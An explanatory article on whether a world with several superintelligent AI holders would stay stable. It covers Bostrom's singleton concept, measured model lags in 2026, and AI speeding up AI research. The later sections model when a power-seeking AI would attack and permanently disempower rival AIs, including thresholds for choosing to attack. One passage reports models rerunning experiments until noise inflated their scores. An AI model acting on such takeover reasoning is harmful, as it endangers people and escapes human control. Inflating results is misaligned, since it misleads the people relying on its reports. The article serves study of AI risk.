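# Multipolar superintelligence: would power divided among many holders be stable?

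## What a multipolar scenario is and what would count as stable

A multipolar scenario is a future in which several actors hold superintelligent AI and none of them controls the rest. The actors might be states, companies, individuals or the AI systems themselves. The opposite is a unipolar scenario, in which one actor controls everyone else. Since the 2000s, philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued over which scenario is more likely, which is more dangerous, and whether a division of power would last.

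Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. The holder of a superintelligence is whoever directs it, or the system itself if it follows its own aims.

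A small head start might matter because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces the next, more capable AI. If each round makes the following round faster, an initial lead of weeks could become very large. A lead big enough to let its owner overpower all rivals together is called a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes Bostrom's description of it as an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

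That standard is hard to meet, and what it takes to meet it changes over time. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require far more than the power to destroy. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can ruin a rival without being able to rule it. It is also hard to tell who has such an advantage, even in hindsight, because it depends on how much damage a rival can absorb as well as on what the leader can do. Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, disagreed about whether the United States had one in 1945, when it alone had atom bombs. One thought it could have struck Soviet cities, rebuilt its stockpile quickly and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union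 had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

### Where the question came from

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) called the end point of unification a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and effectively controls the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The concept is wider than world government. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that every powerful actor follows and helps to enforce. All of these could solve global coordination problems, for instance by stopping an arms race that no participant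 can safely quit on its own.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. His main evidence was the historical movement from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This is weak evidence, because a trend towards larger units can stop with two or ten of them left, and because Bostrom also noted that technology can help or hinder centralization. Better surveillance helps a central power, while cryptography helps those who want to escape one.

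The speed of AI progress became the centre of the dispute in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that one system would do this in weeks or even hours and leave everybody else behind. According to an Econlib post on the debate, Hanson expected superintelligence, if it came, to arrive gradually and in many places, with no sudden advantage for the first mover. They debated again live in June 2011 but did not settle the question, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Much of the later argument about multipolar scenarios grew out of this debate, because the faster an AI can improve itself, the smaller the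 head start it needs to shut everyone else out.

Bostrom's 2014 book then treated the multipolar case as a subject of its own. According to Grace's summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 17*, such a world might arise by itself, or people might create it deliberately because they think it safer. It is also harder to analyse than a world with a singleton, where the outcome depends almost entirely on what the singleton wants. Analysing several powers also requires working out how they interact, which draws on game theory, economics and the study of war. Grace warned readers not to take the book's brief treatment of these outcomes as a sign of consensus that they were unlikely, and named Hanson as perhaps the most vocal opponent of that view.

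### What the word covers

LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* gives the usual short definition of a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Very different futures fit that definition, and an argument that holds in one of them can fail in another.

Multipolar scenarios differ first in the number of holders. Two or three governments can watch each other, negotiate, and usually work out who attacked whom, but ten million private holders cannot do any of this reliably. With that many holders, the behaviour of the most reckless few may matter more than that of the typical holder.

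Holders may also be equal or unequal in power. A world with a clear leader is still multipolar as long as the leader cannot overpower the others, but the followers have more reason than equals would to worry that it soon could.

Multipolar scenarios differ in whether the AI systems obey people, which is the difference writers most often overlook. *The polarity problem draft*, an analysis of whether one powerful AI or several would be safer, assumes AIs that plan strategically, seek power and improve themselves whenever they can, while people are bystanders. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), likewise describes AI systems with different goals, each holding part of the world's power. In *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, by contrast, nuclear-armed states race to build AI, and the race may go wrong through an AI takeover.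 Deterrence and treaties naturally suit competition between states. They apply to competition between AIs only if the AIs have something to lose and can bind themselves, and a treaty between governments is worth little if the systems on either side do not obey the governments that signed it. Mixed cases are also possible, in which one holder controls its system and another only believes it does.

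The line between divided and unified power can be blurry. In one of the multipolar stories in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the nuclear powers agree to move all advanced AI work into one data-centre complex under mutual inspection, where they build a single superintelligence that serves all their administrations. This looks like a singleton by Bostrom's definition, though it has several owners. The label matters less than whether the members can still refuse, resist or leave. Power is divided as long as they can, but not once the shared system can overrule any of them, no matter how many states formally take part.

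### Three tests of stability

"Stable" has the same trouble as "multipolar", since people who call a divided world unstable may have quite different disasters in mind. Three tests keep them apart:

1. No holder eliminates or subdues the others.
2. No ruinous war breaks out among them.
3. People keep real influence over what happens.

Suppose two states each hold superintelligent systems of about equal strength. They never fight, and neither comes to dominate the other. But each hands control of its budget, courts and army to its AI, because a state that kept slower human officials in charge would fall behind the other. After thirty years, human decisions no longer change anything important in either country. This world passes the first two tests and fails the third. If the same two states had instead fought a war that killed a third of their populations and ended in a draw, with elected governments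 still in office on both sides, they would have passed the first and third tests and failed the second.

The first test also differs from the others because failing it is not necessarily bad. A failure shows that a multipolar world did not last, but whether that was a misfortune depends on who won and how. For example, one holder might disable its rivals' data centres overnight without killing anyone, then share its power widely, and many people might be glad that the division had ended.

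Published forecasts do not always keep the three apart. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* sorts the future into a unipolar outcome, a multipolar one, and an existential catastrophe in which humanity is destroyed or disempowered. The post puts the chance that the leading project tries for sole dominance at two in three. It gives such an attempt a one in four chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a multipolar attempt three in four. Together, these estimates imply about a 17 per cent chance of a unipolar outcome, 25 per cent of a multipolar one and 58 per cent of catastrophe. The inputs are personal judgements, and the comparison depends heavily on the gap between one in four and three in four. Even so, a seventh of the catastrophe risk comes from worlds where the leading project was aiming at a division of power. The post does not count a terrible war that humanity survives as a final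 outcome, but as a delay of decades or centuries before the same choice returns. The second test is needed because people living through such a war would not call their situation stable.

All three tests need a time limit. Wu asks only that the situation hold for a significant time. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* requires that no nation gain a decisive strategic advantage until at least the end of the century. The limit matters because small yearly risks add up. If a divided world had a constant 1 per cent chance of collapse each year, its chance of lasting from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 would be about 48 per cent (0.99^74). With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, it would be about 93 per cent. A singleton may not face the same accumulating risk. Bostrom thought that one with good enough surveillance and security technology might be stable for ever. If he is right, such a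 singleton would only need to be established once, while a divided world would have to keep avoiding collapse year after year.

### The two cases in brief

Power divided among many holders could be unstable. If AI speeds up AI research, a modest lead may widen until the leader can disable its rivals, and the leader would have reason to do so before the chance passes. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calls it implausible that several groups would hold a decisive advantage at different times without any of them using it to entrench itself. Rivals who foresee this have a motive to strike early. A bargain would avoid the fight, but each side would have to trust promises that the other may later profit from breaking. If the technology also spreads widely, someone careless or malicious will eventually have it. Even if peace holds, competition may push people out of decisions, because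 the holders that consult them least move fastest.

Defenders of divided power dispute the first step and several of the later ones. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the discussion below Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, agreed that very fast jumps in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such jumps, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. Wu adds that a breakthrough takes time to become usable power, and that rivals need only enough power to resist, which they can usually get sooner than enough to conquer. Weaker holders can also combine against a strong one. Bostrom expected a singleton but fairly stated a positive argument for divided power. In a divided world, other states can overtake a badly run one, its people can leave, and better examples abroad can inspire reform.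 None of these remedies works in a bad singleton, whose failures affect the whole civilisation at once.

### An invented example: A, B and C

An example with three holders, A, B and C, makes the dispute easier to follow. A leads B by three months and C by nine, and every system's capability doubles every six months. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arguments and are not a forecast.

Suppose a system becomes superintelligent at a score of 100, and A reaches that score in month 0. B and C follow the same path as A but later, reaching 100 in month 3 and month 9.

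| Month | A | B | C | A's lead over B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 71 | 35 | 29 |
| 3 | 141 | 100 | 50 | 41 |
| 9 | 283 | 200 | 100 | 83 |
| 12 | 400 | 283 | 141 | 117 |

Only A holds superintelligence for the first three months, so strictly speaking, the multipolar scenario begins in month 3, when B becomes the second holder. C becomes the third in month 9. A's score in the table stays at 1.41 times B's and 2.83 times C's, but its lead in points over each doubles every six months. The balance is therefore steady if ratios decide conflicts, but A is pulling away if absolute gaps decide them.

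B and C together score 106 in month 0 against A's 100, and they stay narrowly ahead in every later month. If capability added up, A could not overpower both at once and would have no decisive strategic advantage. But capability may not add up this way. Two average chess players consulting each other do not beat a grandmaster, though two average armies may well beat one good army.

The example also assumes that all three holders improve at the same constant pace, that nobody steals, copies or sabotages a rival's work, and that each system does what its holder tells it to do. It uses a single score for abilities that in reality would be uneven, so B might be behind A overall but ahead in cyber defence. If A alone doubled its score every four months, starting at month 0, it would reach 800 by month 12, compared with 283 for B and 141 for C, nearly twice their combined score.

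## Whether the leader can pull away from the others

A three-month lead can leave the leader nearly equal to its rivals or completely dominant, depending on how much its system improves in three months. In the example, B follows A's path three months later, so the ratio between their capabilities is the factor by which A has improved over the past three months. In any scenario, the ratio depends on how long the lag is compared with the time the leader needs to double its capability. If that time gets shorter while the lag stays the same, the ratio grows.

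### What a lag is worth

Under steady doubling, the ratio of the leader's capability to a follower's is 2^(L/d), where L is the follower's lag and d is the doubling time. If B is three months behind A and capability doubles every six months, A stays 1.41 times as capable as B. If doubling takes three months, the ratio is 2, and if it takes one month, the ratio is 8. With one-month doubling, C, which is nine months behind, trails A by a factor of 512. Faster doubling makes the same lag produce a larger ratio, but the ratio stays constant as long as the lag and doubling time do, so steady doubling alone never widens the leader's relative advantage.

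B and C's combined score stays slightly above A's only if doubling takes more than about 5.4 months.

A single speed-up that every holder eventually gets raises the leader's ratio over the others for a time, but the ratio keeps rising only if the pace keeps rising. Suppose that any system scoring 100 speeds up its holder's research enough to cut the doubling time from six months to three. A gets this benefit in month 0, B in month 3 and C in month 9. A's ratio over B rises from 1.41 to 2 by month 3 and then stays there, because B is now improving just as quickly. In month 12 the scores are 1,600, 800 and 200.

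The simplest curve on which the leader pulls away has capability proportional to 1/(time left), which reaches infinity at a limit date. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Real capability can't become infinite, so growth must eventually fall below this curve. Until then, the ratio of A's capability to B's is 1 + L/(time left), where L is A's lead in time. A year before the limit date, a three-month lead gives a ratio of 1 + 3/12, or 1.25. That is less than under steady doubling, because A's recent growth was slower. A passes B and C combined about five months before the limit date. The ratio of A to B rises to 4 a month before the date and about 14 a week before it, though B is still only three months behind.

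Under linear growth, the leader's relative advantage shrinks. If A scores 100, B scores 70 and both gain 10 points a month, A stays 30 points ahead, but the ratio of their scores falls from 1.43 to 1.16 after a year and 1.04 after five years.

| Kind of growth | A's capability relative to B's | Over time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 points a month | 1.43 at first, 1.16 a year later | Falls towards 1 |
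| Doubling every six months | 1.41 | Constant |
| Doubling every month | 8 | Constant |
| Speeding up towards a limit date | 1.25 a year before, 4 a month before | Keeps rising |

The return to self-improvement determines which of these growth curves applies. Suppose an AI that does its own research doubles in capability. If it still gains the same number of points a month, growth is linear. If the monthly gain also doubles, growth is a steady doubling, and if the monthly gain quadruples, growth follows the curve with a limit date. Whenever the monthly gain less than doubles, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's eventually falls towards 1.

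### What a runaway would require

A leader therefore first needs high returns to pull away, but indirect evidence suggests that returns are modest. Developers have to multiply the resources they put into training for each further equal cut in a model's prediction errors. Methods have improved at a fairly steady percentage rate while research effort has grown very quickly, which also suggests diminishing returns. This evidence comes from research directed by people, so it may be a poor guide to research directed by a superintelligence.

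The leader also needs to complete many rounds of improvement within the lag between it and its rivals. If training a successor takes three to six months, A can be at most one generation ahead of B. Faster rounds help only if each brings a large enough improvement. After three months, thirteen weekly improvements of 5 per cent would put A at 1.89 times B's level, while improvements of 1 per cent would put it at only 1.14 times. Some early arguments for a sudden takeoff assumed that an AI would think at the speed of a processor, with billions of steps a second, so a round might take hours. Today's language models produce at most a few thousand tokens (word fragments) a second, and the larger ones are slower.

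Chips and electricity set another limit. An AI might devise a better training method in an afternoon, but it would still need computers to test it, and power stations and chip factories take years to build. To pull away within a three-month lead, the leader would have to rely mostly on making better use of the hardware it already owns.

An AI can get around some of these limits. A system that keeps learning while it works can improve without waiting for a successor to be trained, and an AI can rewrite the ordinary software around a trained model in days. Nobody knows how far these gains can go. People have had little success in making themselves generally smarter by practising how to think, but AI systems may not share this limitation.

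Meeting all these conditions within three months looks hard. A nine-month lead gives the leader more time, but even if it pulled away, it would still have to turn its capability into power over its rivals before they caught up.

### Leads that compound without a breakthrough

The leader could still pull away without a sudden takeoff. A better model earns more money, which buys more computing power to train an even better model. Large companies eventually slow down because departments pursue their own aims and communicate badly. Thousands of copies of one AI might avoid much of this, so a large holder could keep the benefits of its size for longer than any company has.

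Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this loop and reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of about eightfold in the part of 2026 that the post covers. User feedback may create a second loop. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead of open-weight ones in at least one technical area, potentially by training directly on user feedback. If so, the company with the most users would have the most feedback to train on.

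Such loops favour whoever is growing fastest, and that need not be the leader. In Todd's own figures, OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, though Anthropic was still the smaller of the two. If OpenAI grew 3.5-fold, Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI would almost triple in a year.

A lead compounds if the leader keeps improving faster than the others. In the earlier variant where A alone doubles every four months, A scores 800 in month 12, and B does not reach 800 until month 21. The lag grows from three months to nine in a year, without any limit date or sudden breakthrough. In practice, this depends on whether a real leader could keep the others from matching its pace.

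### How large the leads are in late 2026

The top American companies are almost level. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, and the newest pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were again roughly level.

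The next group behind them makes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each model's lag by counting the days back to the first publicly available closed model that had matched its score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on December 1. Several earlier flagship models also lagged by two to six months, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days.

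These lags depend on when models are released. Kimi's 64-day lag had grown to 93 days by December 3 because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Averages are steadier. Epoch AI estimates that the typical open-weight lag since January 2026 is four months, or 8 points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the lag has widened slightly at most. At this rate, a point on the index represents roughly two weeks of progress, and a gap of one or two points between the leaders amounts to about a month or less.

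Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months. By the arithmetic above, the leader's advantage is therefore 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, which matches the ratio Mozilla reports. Mozilla estimates that the length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Epoch AI's average moved slightly the other way, so together the two sources suggest no clear trend.

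The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models may therefore seem closer than they are because developers prepare for well-known tests. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model trails by six to seven months in cybersecurity, the field that matters most to a leader thinking of disabling its rivals.

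All these figures compare published models, so the real leads may be larger. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's released models alone could suggest one jump and otherwise no change of pace, but that this interpretation fails once its internal models are included. A company that stopped releasing its best systems could build a lead that outside tests would not detect.

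The lags are also small partly because the leaders give others access to their models. Followers can study a released model and even train on its answers, a practice known as distillation. The example rules out copying, so a follower's three-month lag there reflects only its own work. In reality, the followers' lag might grow quickly if the leader stopped giving others access to its models. Scores on today's tests also cannot show what a given gap would mean between superintelligent systems, because the index measures performance on questions that people set and its points do not translate into power.

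### How much AI already speeds up AI research

A runaway lead depends on AI speeding up AI development, and this feedback now exists, at least in a weak form. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 with unusual access to internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusions that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

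The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the tests are analysed, and it falls from about 2 to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. That difference could mean that Anthropic was pulling away from its competitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two other explanations from METR: the tests may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. The near tie on Epoch's index fits these explanations better than it fits a growing lead.

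Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation is a small piece of evidence about leads, since it means a leading company believes it has knowledge that its rivals lack and that would help them.

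Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in this investigation.

1. A model's capability depends on both the compute used to train it and the quality of the methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
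2. Finding better methods takes labour and also compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. Doubling or tripling output with the same compute then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the boost needed is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, close to the calculated figure, although people are poor judges of this. The calculation uses a very simple model, and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. A leader would struggle to pull away on labour alone, since on these assumptions ten times the labour only doubles progress, because experiments still need chips. But the boost may keep growing with each new model, and Cotra's naive extrapolation of a compounding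 acceleration reaches superintelligence within a year.

A small improvement in models may let a holder do some kinds of research nearly twice as fast as one using an older model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is one narrow task, and optimizing a script suits AI well because every attempt yields a clear measurement.

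AI working alone does much worse at invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether models could devise a training method to match one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, or 35 per cent on a generous reading. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced better-looking scores, so a person would have to check everything they reported.

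Two newer models had probably seen the human method during training, and they still did not match it. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that models have been improving quickly, so a test a year after this one, from autumn 2026, could give a different result.

The two sets of findings are compatible. AI speeds up people who choose the problems and check the answers, but it cannot yet replace them in the full cycle. It is, however, doing more of the cycle without them. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model by itself from a rather vague instruction. Anthropic said in June that no AI had yet designed its own successor without human help, but that this might happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

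Whether the leader can pull away depends on the return to self-improvement, which nobody has measured well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by two METR researchers and seven other economists, models this question. In a note on that work, METR (2026) identifies the link between a more capable model and faster progress in methods as the most uncertain part. An acceleration could stall for lack of data, chips or experiments, or because AI becomes good at research without becoming much better at anything else. The researchers did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

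### Compute as a lasting advantage

If chips limit research, the holder with the most chips may be able to keep advancing faster than its rivals. The widest known gap is between the United States and China. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as its American competitor Nvidia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) finds from satellite images that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

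Neither figure measures everything that Chinese developers can use. The countries are much closer in electrical capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data centres in the United States and more than 24 in China. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026, citing the South China Morning Post) puts this remote access at the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

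Rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation help explain how a country so far behind in chip production could trail by only months in models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in November the American government and AI companies moved to block all three, and suggests that the American lead may grow to nine months, from three to six. That is one commentator's estimate, but the restrictions will be a useful test. If the gap stays small, compute matters less to a follower than these ratios imply. If it widens, the follower had stayed close largely through these three sources, and the forecast for rented chips will also prove too high.

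Compute may matter more as AI takes over research, because AI researchers run on chips. If two holders have equally good human staff but one has ten times the compute, Cotra's simple model puts that holder's research output at the square root of ten, or about 3.2, times the other's. If AI systems do all the work and their number grows in proportion to compute, labour is also ten times larger, and the advantage becomes tenfold. Diminishing returns would shrink the difference in progress. Still, a rival that keeps up today with clever people and few chips could fall behind once AI does the research. In the example with A, B and C, B can hold A's ratio at 2 after the speed-up only if it has enough compute to match A's new pace. C, which gets the same model nine months later and has far fewer chips to run it on, would fall further behind each month.

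## Whether the leader can disable its rivals before they can defend themselves

A leader could win without being vastly more capable than its rivals if its attack is ready before their defences are. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled this race mathematically in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper they circulated for comments. It seems never to have been published in a journal. The Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein* page lists a journal for another of their joint papers but not for this one.

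The Lag-Attack-Defense model is about power-seeking AIs that act for themselves. It also fits a government or company with an obedient AI, as long as the attack time includes the time people need to decide whether to attack.

### A race measured in days

The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

- **Takeoff time (TT)** runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is free to pursue its aims and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
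- **Lag (LT)** is the time between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- **Attack time (AT)** is how long an AI needs, once its takeoff is over, to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time (DT)** is how long it needs to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack here means any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no finished defence. A finished defence stops every attack.

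Start the clock when A's takeoff begins. A's attack can land at time TT + AT. B's takeoff begins later, by the lag, so B's defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. A wins if its attack comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels, leaving

AT < DT + LT

The length of the takeoff doesn't affect whether A can attack before B can defend itself, because both AIs have to go through a takeoff of the same length. Whether it takes a week or a year, it delays A's attack and B's defence equally.

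The rule favours the leader. If A needs 120 days to attack and B is 90 days behind, B has only 30 days to build a defence. If the lag is longer than the attack time, A strikes before B's AI can start defending. And if defending takes longer than attacking, A wins however small its lead, even if both takeoffs start on the same day.

### From guesses to a probability

Nobody knows any of these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to work with guesses. The simpler one requires only ranking the three times that matter. In their example, the lag probably lasts months, attack and defence take days, and defence takes roughly half as long as attack. They divide their confidence among the six possible rankings as follows.

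| Ranking, longest first | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Leader wins |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Leader wins |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Leader wins |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the lengths |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the lengths |

The four rankings in which the leader is sure to win have a combined probability of 0.92. The leader's overall chance of winning is at least that high, because it can also win in the other two. For example, if an attack takes 100 days, the lag is 60 days and a defence takes 50, the attack is the longest of the three, but the leader still wins because the lag and defence together take 110 days.

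The 0.92 figure illustrates the method and is not a forecast. Nearly all of it comes from the guess that attacks take days while lags last months. Someone who expected slow attacks, quick defences and short lags would get a much smaller bound from the same table.

The other method gives each duration an average and a standard deviation, which measures spread. Suppose A's attack takes 120 days on average, with a standard deviation of 40. B's defence averages 45 days and B's lag averages 90, each with a standard deviation of 20. These numbers, like the rest of the example, are invented. Suppose also that the three durations are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

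A's margin of victory is DT + LT − AT, which averages 45 + 90 − 120 = 15 days. Its standard deviation is √(20² + 20² + 40²), or about 49 days. The average margin is therefore 0.31 standard deviations above zero, so if the margin is normally distributed, A has about a 62 per cent chance of winning the race.

If B's average lag is only 45 days, B finishes its defence around day 90, a month before A's attack is ready, and A's chance drops to 0.27. Other lags, with the same deviation of 20 days, give these results:

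| Average lag | A's chance of winning the race |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.18 |
| 45 days | 0.27 |
| 75 days | 0.50 |
| 90 days (B) | 0.62 |
| 120 days | 0.82 |
| 270 days (C) | Over 0.99 |

In late 2026 the leading American companies are about a month apart or less, and the typical open-weight model is about four months behind. If those gaps carried over to superintelligent systems, the leading company would have a 0.18 chance of disabling its nearest competitor before it could defend itself, and a 0.82 chance against a holder relying on open weights. The lags are based on measurements, but the attack and defence times, which matter just as much, are not.

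The speed of AI still matters even though takeoff time cancels out, because a more capable AI might plan both attacks and defences in fewer days while the lag stayed at 90 days. Halving the attack and defence times and their spreads raises A's chance of success from 0.62 to 0.96, while doubling them lowers it to 0.26. Slowing both helps the follower because its defence takes less time than the attack, so the gap between them grows and offsets more of its lag. If defence took longer than the attack, no change of speed would save the follower.

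Treating attack and defence times as independent is a simplification, because an AI that attacks quickly probably defends quickly too. A correlation of 0.8 between them would raise A's chance from 0.62 to 0.67 with the longer lag and lower it from 0.27 to 0.19 with the shorter one. Normal distributions also allow impossible negative times, but these are rare enough to ignore with these numbers.

### Whether the leader would choose to attack

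A leader that could win might still prefer not to try. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore give the leader three outcomes to weigh: victory, worth V; a failed attack, worth F; and no attack at all, worth N. If its chance of winning is p, attacking is worth pV + (1 − p)F on average. This is more than N when

p > (N − F)/(V − F)

Suppose A values victory at 100, leaving B alone at 70 and a failed attack at 20. The threshold for attacking is (70 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 0.625. A's chance of beating B is 0.62, so A holds back. If B were 91 days behind instead of 90, A would attack. A slight misjudgement of a rival's progress could therefore start a war.

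If A expected B to be unable to hit back and unwilling to stop trading, the value of a failed attack might rise to 60. The threshold would then drop to 10/40, or 0.25, and A would attack even with a lead of only 45 days, when it expects to fail almost three times out of four.

| Value of a failed attack | Chance A needs | With a 90-day lead (0.62) | With a 45-day lead (0.27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −300 (ruinous war) | 0.925 | Holds back | Holds back |
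| 0 | 0.70 | Holds back | Holds back |
| 20 | 0.625 | Holds back | Holds back |
| 60 | 0.25 | Attacks | Attacks |
| 70 (no worse than peace) | 0 | Attacks | Attacks |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more to an AI than peace, and peace somewhat more than a failed attack. Peace is worth less if the rival will compete for the same resources, or may one day overtake the leader and attack it. If an attack fails, the leader loses whatever it spent, and may also lose trade or face retaliation. They conclude that potential attackers will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, but this conclusion is about power-seeking AIs. A company whose directors mostly want to sell software would value disabling its competitors much less, and might need to be nearly certain of success before it tried.

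A's chance of winning also depends on whether B defends itself. If A thought there was a one in ten chance that B had no defence, its estimate of winning would rise from 0.62 to 0.66, and it would attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that followers will defend themselves even when the odds are poor, because almost any chance of survival is better than none. But they assume that a follower gives up almost nothing by defending itself successfully. Suppose B values survival at 100 and destruction at 0, and building a defence lowers its payoff by 5. Since the defence works 38 per cent of the time, B should build it only if it thinks an attack is more than about 13 per cent likely.

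If B is sure to defend, A will not attack. If A will not attack, B does better without a defence, but then A will attack. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own policy, B defends about 99 per cent of the time and A attacks about 13 per cent of the time, so A disables B in roughly 8 per cent of cases. That is far below 0.62, and the difference comes entirely from what the two sides want and expect of each other.

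### When the follower can attack, or nobody knows who leads

In a fuller version of the model, both A and B can attack or defend, whereas so far A has only attacked and B has only defended. B can win by striking first only if its attack lands before A finishes a defence. Because B starts later, this requires LT + AT < DT. With the 90-day lag, the chance of that is below one in a thousand. B would also be undefended while it prepared its attack, and A could strike it first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect followers to defend, and they think that letting both sides choose changes little.

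That conclusion depends on defence being fairly quick. If a defence took 200 days on average, B's attack would succeed with a probability of 0.42 when A defended itself instead of striking first. A would therefore have good reason to fear B, and its safest response would be to attack.

Doubt about who is ahead has a larger effect. An AI developed in secret may know that it and its rival are 90 days apart without knowing which of them is ahead. With that gap, an attack on a rival that defends has a 0.62 chance of success if the attacker is ahead, and almost none if it is behind. An AI that thinks either position equally likely therefore has about a 0.31 chance of winning by attacking. It could also be attacked by a rival that started earlier. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that, for both reasons, an AI that is unsure of its position will lean towards defence.

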